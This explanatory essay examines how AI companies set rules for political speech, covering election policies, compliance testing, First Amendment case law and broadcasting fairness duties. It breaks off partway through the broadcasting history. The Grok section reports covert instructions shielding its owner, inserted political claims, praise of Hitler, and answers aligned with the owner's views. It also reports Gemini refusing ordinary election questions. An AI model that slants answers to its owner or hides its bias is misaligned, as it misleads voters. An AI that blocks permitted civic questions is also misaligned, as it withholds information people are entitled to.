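# AI companies as judges of permissible political speech: election rules, partisan bias and oversight

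## What AI companies decide about political speech, and by what means

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems decide what political work those systems will do. The best-known of these systems are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. Any of them can draft a speech, write to a voter, explain a ballot measure or argue for a party's tax plan. How much of this a chatbot will do, and for whom, depends largely on rules that its company writes and can change at any time.

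About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. That figure comes from a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey quoted in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer voters' questions. Political pressure on AI companies has grown along with their audience, and *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes it as coming from two directions. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election material. Critics on the right accuse the same companies of building models biased against conservatives.

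Few people on either side want an AI company to favour a party, but people disagree about how to prevent it and how to reassure voters that it hasn't happened. Some would leave the rules to the companies. Others would impose duties of balance like those American broadcasters once had, have the government act against hidden political slant, ban whole kinds of political use for everyone, or have an independent body oversee the companies' rules.

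### Five places where a company decides

A *usage policy* is a company's published rules for what customers may do with its AI system. It applies both to a person using the chatbot and to a consultant who builds a product on the model, and the company can cut off a customer who breaks it.

*Behaviour rules* are the instructions and training a company uses to shape how its model answers, including what it refuses. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for answers that reflect a chosen set of traits. It also adds written instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on its own site, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Under these rules, the model can refuse a customer's request even if the customer has broken no published rule, and Anthropic acknowledges in its usage policy that a blocked answer does not by itself indicate a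 violation.

A product's behaviour can also change while the published policy stays the same. In early 2024, according to 9to5Google, Google had Gemini decline many election questions with the reply that it was "still learning how to answer this question". Around February 2, 2026, when States United was already testing the AI summaries in Google's search engine, many election questions began to return only a list of links. Spot checks suggested that other subjects still got written summaries on the same days.

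Companies also choose their *sources for voting information*. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration deadlines and polling places. OpenAI uses the data in ChatGPT's answers, Anthropic shows a banner that links to the nonprofit's TurboVote site, and Google combines the data with material from state and local governments. xAI's Grok began sending users to Vote.gov after five secretaries of state complained in August 2024 that it had given false ballot deadlines for their states, Weatherbed reported in The Verge.

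The choice of source can affect candidates as well as voters, and leaving out a minor candidate can hurt them even if nobody at the company has a political motive. In January and February 2026, States United collected 402 answers about elections in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and found no factual errors. The previous autumn, the error rate had been 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for its answers about races for governor, and 88.9% of those answers left out at least one declared candidate. Arizona, which had nine or more declared candidates, accounted for most of the omissions. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works after those tests, but it describes the data as covering voting procedures, so the connection may do little to prevent these omissions.

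The *advertising policy* determines whether campaigns can buy space next to the answers. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bans ads for candidates and parties, ads on contested issues, ads that encourage voting, and even public service announcements from government bodies. OpenAI also keeps ordinary ads out of conversations that involve political advocacy. Meta and Google sell political advertising. Meta requires advertisers to pass an authorisation process first, according to its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. Google requires verification, a "paid for by" line and disclosure of synthetic content, according to its trust and safety chief Richardson (2026) in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*.

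The companies also enforce their rules against accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all combine automated detection with human investigators. Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or terminate a customer. OpenAI may restrict or end access, and it hears appeals. Most of the enforcement they publicise concerns covert operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, includes influence operations among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

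Companies have more discretion in enforcement than their published rules show. OpenAI reserves the right to grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. Google allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions for government customers. None of these clauses mentions candidates or parties. Still, if a company gave one campaign an exception and denied it to a rival, the careful wording of the underlying rule would do little to ensure equal treatment.

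### From the first bans to the current rules

In January 2024, at the start of a presidential election year, OpenAI revised its usage policy and announced that people could not use its tools to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. Within days, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, it suspended the account of a startup called Delphi. Delphi had used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that answered voters as though it were Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. The chatbot displayed a notice that it was an AI. A pro-Phillips super PAC (a committee that may raise unlimited money if it does not coordinate with the candidate) had commissioned it. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating a person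 without consent.

That appeared to be a straightforward application of the rule, but OpenAI had been much less strict elsewhere. In August 2023 the same newspaper had reported that ChatGPT would readily write messages aimed at particular groups of voters, for Donald Trump or for Joe Biden, although OpenAI's rules already forbade campaign material tailored to demographic groups. A company can find and stop a public chatbot with a developer's name on the account more easily than a staff member who pastes ChatGPT's paragraphs into a mailing. If the company acts only on the violations it happens to notice, its ban falls hardest on campaigns that use AI openly.

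Anthropic began with a stricter rule than OpenAI's. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, prohibited using Claude to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, that forbade even one persuasive paragraph about a school bond. Anthropic (2024) repeated the ban in a statement before the November election. It dropped the ban the following year, explaining in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found the blanket approach hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, it prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter targeting.

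### The rules in force for the 2026 midterms

On election day, November 3, 2026, OpenAI's usage policy banned "political campaigning" in just those two words. The phrase appears both in a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* and in *Usage policies* (2026), a revision that took effect seventeen days after the vote. Read on its own, the phrase seems to bar candidates from using ChatGPT at all.

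*Political Campaigning Restrictions*, in OpenAI's help centre, defines campaigning much more narrowly, as generating or distributing *scaled campaign messaging*. This is OpenAI's term for mass-produced or automatically distributed material for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, prepare staff memos, plan events, analyse data and brainstorm slogans. It may also get help with a speech, script or talking points if a person will deliver them.

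The prohibited list covers campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts and personalised ads. It also covers messages adapted to individuals or segments of the electorate, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". A campaign may not ask the model which voter or donor should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. These limits apply equally to all users, including volunteers and candidates.

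Bernard noticed the mismatch in June 2026, when he compared the ban in the formal policy with OpenAI's election statement, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The statement, last updated two weeks before the vote, also uses the narrower formula and adds translation and "everyday writing" to the permitted work. The mismatch matters for fairness because a cautious campaign that reads only the short text will forgo help that its better-informed rival is using legitimately, and because whoever enforces the policy can choose between two standards.

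The narrow definition is also imprecise, because OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". Five thousand emails plainly qualify, but a single fundraising email could count as either "everyday writing", which is allowed, or "campaign emails", which are prohibited. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that produces or adapts messaging at scale or automates its distribution. This is sensible advice, but it leaves OpenAI to decide borderline cases.

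Anthropic restricted ordinary campaigning less. Its April 2026 election statement ruled out deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud and misleading information about voting, but treated requests to create campaign content as legitimate. The policy in force on election day also banned personalised targeting of voters using individual profiles or data. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* no longer includes that ban or any general ban on voter targeting. It focuses on deception: fake personas, concealed sponsors, false information about candidates or voting, and automated messages to voters that hide that they come from AI. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company terms, had captured the new version by October 21 and gives its effective date as November 12, nine days after the midterms.

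Google has no rule specifically about campaigning. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from spreading misleading claims about democratic processes, impersonating someone or passing off AI output as purely human work, in each case "in order to deceive". It also bans spam. For the midterms, Google added limits on misleading election images. Richardson states that the company enforces its rules against misleading voters "consistently regardless of political affiliation", but offers no figures that would let an outsider check this.

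xAI, which now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI, has even less specific rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) contains nothing specific to elections or campaigns, so a political customer has to look to its general prohibitions on spamming, deceptive impersonation, fabricated endorsements and misleading people about the use of AI. Bernard, citing the San Francisco Standard, adds that Grok readily endorses candidates, which another company's behaviour rules might well prevent. The social network X, in the same corporate group, does have election rules. Sifaoui's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (2025) describes them as aimed at misleading content that could affect participation in elections. These rules are part of X's community guidelines and do not cover what a campaign produces with Grok and sends out elsewhere.

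Meta's published election rules mostly cover advertising. Meta (2026) requires advertisers to disclose certain uses of AI in political ads, and since June it has added information to ads that it detects were made with other companies' AI tools. Bernard found no description in Meta's election statement of safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot or for Llama, the company's family of downloadable models, although Llama's terms prohibit disinformation. Enforcement would be harder for Llama, because Meta has no account to suspend when a campaign runs the model on its own computers.

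### What Anthropic's compliance test measures

Of these companies, Anthropic has published the most specific figures on whether its models follow its election policy. It wrote 600 prompts modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic resources. The appropriate response was to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time.

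Including legitimate requests was a good decision, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The scores depend on how hard the prompts are. Anthropic also ran longer simulated conversations in which a user worked step by step towards an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to manipulate opinion through fake personas or fabricated content. In these conversations, the share of appropriate responses fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6, without the extra monitoring that applies once the models are in public use.

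If a model makes no mistakes on 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is the 95% confidence limit given by a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials. The limit holds only for requests like the ones in the test, and people who want misinformation will look for different ones.

A more basic limitation in judging whether Claude favours a party is that the test measures compliance with Anthropic's own policy. In 2024 that policy prohibited requests to promote a candidate, but by 2026 refusing such a request would count as an error. A model can score 100% under either rule, so the score doesn't show which rule is fairer. The published figures also don't separate requests on behalf of Republicans from those on behalf of Democrats. Claude could write a strong speech for one side and a weak one for the other and still pass, because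 it would have complied with both requests. Anthropic tests political even-handedness separately.

### Two candidates and three requests

Suppose that an incumbent member of Congress and a poorly funded challenger in the same district go to each company with the same three requests. Each wants a draft speech, 5,000 emails tailored to individual voters from a database, and a chatbot on the campaign website that answers questions from the public. Both are honest about who they are. The published rules give these answers:

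| Company | Speech draft | 5,000 tailored emails | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Banned, even with human review | Banned |
| Anthropic, on election day | Allowed | Banned, because individual data drive the tailoring | No specific ban; must not deceive |
| Anthropic, since November 12 | Allowed | Allowed if sponsor and AI origin are not concealed | Allowed if it discloses that it is an AI |
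| Google | Allowed | Allowed unless deceptive or spam | Allowed unless deceptive |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Allowed | Allowed unless spam or misleading about AI use | Allowed if open about AI use |
| Meta (Llama) | No campaign rule | No campaign rule; disinformation banned | No campaign rule; disinformation banned |

Every row applies to both candidates alike. In that sense each company has a *viewpoint-neutral rule*, one whose wording applies equally to every side, though its effects may differ. OpenAI's ban, for example, could hurt the challenger more. The incumbent has paid staff who can write to different groups of voters and answer the public's questions, while the challenger has neither the staff nor the money and loses a cheap substitute for them. But the ban might instead narrow the gap between the two, because an incumbent usually has a larger database of supporters and so more use for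 5,000 tailored emails. The wording alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

*Partisan bias* means treating one party or side worse than another in the same position. OpenAI would show partisan bias if it suspended the challenger for sending the emails but ignored the incumbent who had done the same. A model would show it if, when asked for the two speeches, it regularly did better work for one party's candidates. An evenly applied rule is not biased in this sense just because it affects one side more.

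The *appearance of bias* consists of facts that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect partisan bias, whether or not there is any. The Dean.Bot case included some facts of this kind. A challenger to a sitting president lost a campaign tool days before a primary, under a rule that OpenAI was not enforcing against much less publicized uses of ChatGPT. The reported facts don't show that OpenAI wanted to help Biden, and the bot did break two of OpenAI's rules. An outsider could still reasonably ask why OpenAI suspended this account and not others, and OpenAI could have answered more convincingly if it had published a record of whom else it had suspended.

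The timing of a rule change can raise the same suspicion. Anthropic's removal of its targeting ban took effect after the midterms, so neither party could use it in that campaign. If the company had made the change in early October, campaigns with their voter data ready would have gained an advantage, and their opponents would have wanted to know who had heard about it in advance.

The challenger can, however, switch to another model. OpenAI's refusal to produce the emails does not bind Google or xAI, and a campaign with some technical skill can run a downloadable model itself. If the strictest company bans the emails, such a campaign has to change suppliers and perhaps use a weaker model. A campaign whose one volunteer knows only ChatGPT may go without the emails.

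## The case for leaving the rules to the companies

The case for company discretion starts from customers' freedom to switch companies. Supporters argue that several companies with different rules, each at risk of losing customers, will treat voters and candidates better than a single standard written by politicians, even if some of those companies' rules are unwise. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made this argument in its 2026 comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It reasoned that companies that keep disappointing their users will lose them, and that anyone can try competing chatbots before settling on one.

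Competition matters partly because people disagree about what counts as a fair political answer. A chatbot asked about voter ID laws could give each party's argument equal space, or it could report what researchers have found about fraud and turnout, which may please one party more than the other. Whoever wrote a legal standard would have to choose between these approaches, and any mistake would affect every chatbot. If companies decide for themselves, a mistake affects one company's users, who can go elsewhere. Their options already include the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Gab AI, from a social network popular on the American right.

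Companies can also correct a bad rule quickly. Anthropic's ban on promoting candidates, for example, lasted little more than a year. Legislatures tend to be slower. Colorado's governor and attorney general had reservations about the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, but according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, lawmakers trying to amend it could agree only to postpone it. However, a company could also drop a safeguard just as quickly, even a week before an election.

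Perhaps the strongest reason to leave the rules to companies is distrust of the government as a judge of political balance. The officials who would write or enforce such a rule belong to parties that compete in the elections it would affect. In 2004 the liberal group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the FTC could not judge the slogan without judging the news. In 2020 Republican lawmakers wanted the agency to act against "censorship" by technology platforms, and its Republican chairman replied that its authority did not cover political content. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite both refusals in opposing a new FTC proposal on slanted AI answers. The next administration would inherit any power the FTC gained, and people who trust the current one to judge whether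 Claude is biased may not trust its successor to judge Grok.

### Compelled replies in newspapers

American law strongly supports this distrust. The First Amendment restricts the government's power over speech and does not bind private companies, so it protects a publisher's *editorial discretion*, the freedom to choose what to carry. The leading case on political candidates is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974).

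In 1972 Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organisation, ran for the Florida House of Representatives, and the Miami Herald printed two scathing editorials against him. A 1913 Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply free of charge, as conspicuously as the attack and in the same type, provided the reply was no longer than the attack. Refusing was a crime, but the Herald refused, and Tornillo sued.

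The Court took the argument for the law seriously. When the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791, starting a newspaper was cheap and readers could find many opinions. By the 1970s, chains owned many of the papers, and newspapers competed effectively in only 4% of large cities. Tornillo's supporters argued that a few owners could therefore "manipulate popular opinion", and that almost no one else could afford to start a rival paper. People now make a similar argument about AI companies.

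The Court acknowledged that there might be some truth in this but struck down the law for two reasons. Printing a reply costs money and takes up space, so editors might avoid criticising candidates, and voters would then learn less. And even if a reply cost nothing, decisions about what goes into a newspaper and how it treats public issues, "whether fair or unfair", belong to its editors. Justice Byron White, concurring, accepted that under this rule public debate will sometimes leave out important views.

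A chatbot isn't short of space as a newspaper is, so the argument about space hardly applies to it. The worry about avoidance does apply, because a company that had to prove its answers about every candidate were balanced might decide it was safer to answer no questions about candidates, much as Google did with Gemini in early 2024. The argument about editors' choices would protect a chatbot only if courts regard its company as something like an editor. The medium can also matter, since the Supreme Court upheld a duty on broadcasters to air replies in Red Lion in 1969.

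### Social media feeds and the question the Court left open

Fifty years after Tornillo, the Court applied the same principle to social media. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of their viewpoint. The law's main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged this law and a similar one in Florida.

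In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent both cases back without a final decision. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so the lower courts should have considered all of the laws' applications, including any to services such as direct messaging. But the majority explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A company that selects, orders and labels other people's posts is expressing something of its own, as parade organisers do when they decide who may march. The First Amendment protects that expression even if the company accepts almost everything and excludes only a few messages. The government may not override those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

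A law that required chatbots to treat both parties' positions equally would have much the same purpose as the Texas law. If courts treat chatbot answers like feeds, it would probably fail for the same reason. But the Court named competition law as a legitimate way for governments to protect access to many sources of information. It also applied a less demanding test to the parts of the two laws that made platforms explain their decisions to users, asking whether that duty unduly burdens expression.

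The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, explained in a separate opinion why this might matter. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision even though software does the deleting. But Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model is used to determine what counts as hateful. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by EPIC, a privacy group that reads the decision narrowly, counts Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch as sharing this concern.

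In August 2026, a federal trial judge in California addressed part of the open question when refusing to block a state law restricting addictive feeds for minors. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) describes the ruling as treating a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests, not the platform's speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the decision for protecting a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one.

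If other courts follow this reasoning, an AI company's constitutional protection could depend on how it shapes its model. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints even-handedly, whoever is asking. That training reflects people's judgement about what good answers look like, much like the platform standards the Supreme Court protected. A model that had simply learned to tell users what they like to hear would have less in common with those standards. A company that writes down its political behaviour rules may therefore have a stronger constitutional claim than one that says its model has no standards of its own.

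### Whether a chatbot's answer is the company's speech

Nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answer before the user does, whereas a newspaper editor can read a column before it is printed. The first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which did not concern politics. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot that played a character from Game of Thrones.

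The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and Judge Anne Conway refused on May 21, 2025. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as Legal Newsline reported. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

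Conway made this decision at an early stage, before the two sides had gathered evidence, and could have changed her mind later, so it is weaker than a ruling that chatbot answers are not speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. *The Listener’s First Amendment*, a law review article, contrasts her decision with *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025. In that case, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely named him as an embezzler. The judge applied the ordinary rules for publishers and ruled for OpenAI. Those rules include the First Amendment requirement that a public figure prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

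The two sides disagree about how much human choice lies behind a chatbot's answer. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in the Garcia case that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or an intended message. ICLE replies that people choose the training material, decide how the model processes it and write the policies that govern its output. It compares chatbots to search engines, which several federal trial courts have protected. In *Zhang v. Baidu*, for example, a New York federal court rejected a suit accusing a Chinese search engine of censoring pro-democracy material, because the search engine was entitled to choose its results.

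Both descriptions are partly right, and the mixture varies within a single answer. Anthropic's employees didn't choose the sentences Claude writes about a tax plan, but they did write the instruction to present opposing views fairly, and a law on political balance would be aimed at instructions like that one. On this reasoning, a company's political behaviour rules have a better claim to protection than most of what its chatbot produces, and the Garcia ruling bears on them only slightly. But ICLE goes too far when it concludes that AI companies "readily meet" the constitutional test, because trial courts still disagree about it.

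In two further lawsuits, AI companies claim First Amendment protection. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI law, arguing that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the state was forcing the company to change its training data and instructions. xAI relies on Moody, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. A judge paused enforcement on April 27 until the court could rule on xAI's request for a longer block, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). In Florida, a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

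### Shaping an answer and turning away a customer

Defenders of company discretion often describe all of a company's political rules as editing. This description fits rules about how a model behaves fairly well. When a voter asks Claude about a tax plan, Anthropic's training and instructions affect what the voter reads, much as an editor's decisions would.

The comparison to a newspaper fits usage policies less well. When OpenAI refuses to write 5,000 campaign emails, it is declining work that would have gone out under the candidate's name, perhaps without readers ever knowing that OpenAI was involved. That makes it more like a print shop turning away a job than a newspaper choosing its columns.

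The Supreme Court has let governments require private institutions to admit outsiders when this did not interfere with the institutions' own expression. California could require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, and Congress could require law schools to admit military recruiters. The majority in Moody v. NetChoice noted that an institution can be expressing itself in one activity and not in another. The law schools would have had a much stronger case if Congress had tried to control their classes.

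A good reply is that a mall owner only provides space, while a language model composes the words, as a human speechwriter does, and a speechwriter can surely turn down a candidate. In its Colorado suit, xAI also cites *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Court ruled in 2023 that Colorado could not compel a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. By analogy, an AI company could say that it will not write what it objects to.

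This reply is most convincing when a company refuses one side because it dislikes that side's message, which is plain partisan bias. It is less convincing for OpenAI's actual rule, which lets ChatGPT help with a speech for any candidate but refuses to write mass emails for any of them. OpenAI doesn't object to what the emails would say, so it is harder to call the refusal an editorial judgement. The Constitution might therefore give more protection to a biased refusal than to an even-handed one, which is awkward for fair elections.

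Justice Clarence Thomas has suggested a way to regulate a company's service without regulating its speech. Common carriers, such as telephone companies, have long had to serve all comers, and in Moody he urged the lower courts to keep considering that doctrine for social media. A legislature could adopt a narrower rule for AI, requiring a company that sells campaign tools to one lawful candidate to sell them to rivals on the same terms. The company could still keep a ban that applied to everyone, and the law would not regulate the model's own answers about politics.

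No court has decided whether the First Amendment allows a law requiring AI companies to serve rival candidates. Even if it does, companies would have no such duty until a legislature created one. But the legal case for company discretion looks considerably stronger for a chatbot's answers to voters than for a decision to end a campaign's access.

### Grok as the hard case

The main objection to company discretion is that a few companies supply most of the chatbots people use, and an owner can slant the answers without telling anyone. Competition can discourage this only if users notice the slant. A voter who gets different answers from Grok and ChatGPT can't easily tell whether the cause is different training data, an honest difference of judgement or an order from the owner.

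xAI's Grok shows how this can happen. Elon Musk controls the company, and in 2024 he was both a major donor to Donald Trump's campaign and a prominent campaigner for him. In February 2025 users found that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

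In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised stricter review of such changes and began publishing Grok's instructions. In early July xAI itself instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI removed the instruction and apologised, blaming a code update that had made Grok echo extremist posts.

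Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked for what Musk or xAI had said in order to align itself with them. The company then told Grok not to rely on their stated beliefs. By this account, nobody at xAI had ordered Grok to follow Musk, and a model can lean towards its owner simply because it has information about who the owner is.

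In April 2026 xAI told the Colorado court that it had developed Grok to answer "only evidence and reason", without regard to ideological bias, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). Yet Bernard noted that Grok reportedly endorses candidates. Under Tornillo, a newspaper may endorse any candidate, and xAI can argue that Grok may too. But readers of an editorial page know they are reading the paper's opinion, while a user who believes xAI's description of Grok may mistake an endorsement for a neutral finding.

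### What choice and publicity can correct

Defenders of company discretion can fairly reply that publicity worked in 2025. Users and journalists exposed each of these changes within days, and xAI reversed or revised every one. No regulator would have acted as fast. ICLE makes a similar point about Google, which quickly revised its chatbot after critics attacked its false and ideologically charged output.

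The Grok changes were unusually easy to catch, however. Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X, where thousands of people can compare them, and some of the instructions were so crude that any reader could see the problem. If a company instead used training to make its model slightly more favorable to one party's candidates in private conversations, publishing the model's instructions, as xAI now does, wouldn't reveal the bias. Exposure also did little to prevent the next failure. The July episode came less than two months after xAI had promised stricter review.

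Switching also has limits. Some users will stay with a chatbot because its slant flatters their own views. A market with a conservative chatbot and a progressive one might satisfy its customers, as partisan newspapers did, without giving anyone a neutral answer. Many people also use whichever AI comes with a service they already have, such as Grok on X or the summaries in Google's search results. And if users discover a slant after an election, switching comes too late to change their votes.

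Downloadable models such as Llama, often called open-weight models, give users more independence from the companies that make them. A company can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded, and researchers can test that copy for as long as they like. But the company's training has already influenced the model's answers about politics, and removing that influence takes skill, so these models are more useful to a campaign with a technical volunteer than to a voter who asks a question on a phone.

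## The case for balance duties like those of broadcasting

A slanted chatbot can keep its customers if they don't notice the slant, or if they like it. Supporters of balance duties therefore want a protection that doesn't depend on users noticing, and they can point to radio and television as precedents. For most of a century, American law has made stations offer rival candidates comparable airtime. For almost four decades, federal rules also made them air contrasting views on public issues. The stations remained private businesses that chose their own programmes. Supporters argue that an AI company that answers political questions for millions of voters and sells writing tools to the candidates should owe the public at least as much.

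A legal duty has two advantages over customers' freedom to switch to another AI company. It applies during the campaign, when a correction can still help, and it gives a candidate whom a company has turned away a way to complain. But "equal time" and "the fairness doctrine," which people often confuse, are different rules, and some broadcasting rules would suit AI much better than others.

### What the law has asked of broadcasters

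The *fairness doctrine* was a policy of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. From 1949 it required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. Stations chose the speakers and the format, and did not have to give each side equal time. They could answer Monday's editorial in favour of a power plant with an interview with an opponent on Thursday. The doctrine was mainly about issues, so a candidate who only wanted more coverage had no claim under it.

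Under the *equal-time rule*, a station that lets one candidate appear must give rivals for the same office a comparable opportunity if they ask within seven days. Congress wrote the rule into the Communications Act of 1934, and it still applies. According to *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the station doesn't have to notify the rivals but must promptly record the appearance in a public online file. Only the candidate's own appearance counts, so a host can praise a candidate at length without triggering the rule.

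The law also forbids stations to censor what candidates say during this airtime. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a station therefore could not be liable for defamation in a candidate's speech.

In the same year, Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events from the equal-time rule. The FCC had ruled that Chicago stations owed airtime to Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, because their newscasts had shown his opponents. To decide whether an interview programme qualifies, the FCC considers whether it is regularly scheduled, who controls it, and whether its producers choose guests for their newsworthiness or to help or harm a candidacy.

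A third rule, *reasonable access*, comes from a 1971 campaign finance law. It requires commercial stations to give or sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office, so a station that turns away every candidate complies with the equal-time rule but breaks this one. Candidates for governor or mayor have no such right. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *CBS v. FCC* (1981), after the television networks refused to sell President Carter's campaign half an hour of airtime in December 1979.

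### Red Lion and the shortage of frequencies

The constitutional case for these duties rests on a dispute over a fifteen-minute broadcast. In November 1964 WGCB, a small Pennsylvania station, aired an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station wanted him to pay, but the FCC ordered it to give him the time for free.

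The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the government has to license some applicants and refuse others. Those who receive licenses have no stronger constitutional claim to a frequency than those who are refused. Congress and the FCC may therefore treat a licensee as a trustee who has to share the frequency with people who hold other views. The Court held that the rights of viewers and listeners are "paramount" over those of the broadcaster.

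This whole argument depends on the shortage of frequencies. If anyone could broadcast, the government would have no reason to choose among applicants, and successful applicants would owe nothing to those it rejected. In Tornillo, five years after Red Lion, the Court struck down a similar right of reply against newspapers without mentioning the earlier case.

The broadcasters had warned that stations would avoid controversy if every attack might require them to give away airtime. The justices considered this speculative and noted that the FCC could insist on coverage of public issues. But they said they could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine was reducing coverage instead of adding to it.

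### Repeal, and what happened to radio

By 1985 the FCC had decided that experience did show this. It relied heavily on broadcasters' accounts of programmes they had dropped or avoided, though broadcasters had an interest in giving them. Two years later, in a case about a Syracuse television station's advertisements for a nuclear plant, it stopped enforcing the doctrine. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the FCC, quotes the agency's conclusion that the doctrine was "contrary to the public interest" and unconstitutional. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal without deciding the constitutional question. The Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion, and the FCC still relies on it, citing the decision in its response to ABC, *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

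In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa compared radio station formats before and after the doctrine's repeal and found that news, talk and public affairs programming had grown markedly. This is what one would expect if the doctrine had made such programming risky.

The timing fits, but in the same years music listeners were moving to FM, which left AM stations needing something else to broadcast, and national syndication made talk shows cheap. A station's format is also a poor measure of balance. Ten new talk stations that each argue one side add to the amount of political speech, but a listener loyal to one of them may hear fewer opposing views than before. Hazlett and Sosa's result is good evidence against the claim that the doctrine produced more coverage, but it doesn't settle whether the doctrine made coverage fairer.

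The equal-time rule has also deterred political programmes. Congress suspended it in 1960 so that the networks could show Kennedy and Nixon debating without also inviting minor candidates. The next general-election presidential debates took place in 1976, after the FCC had decided that debates could count as news events. Front-runners had their own reasons to avoid debating in between, so the rule was probably only part of the reason for the gap.

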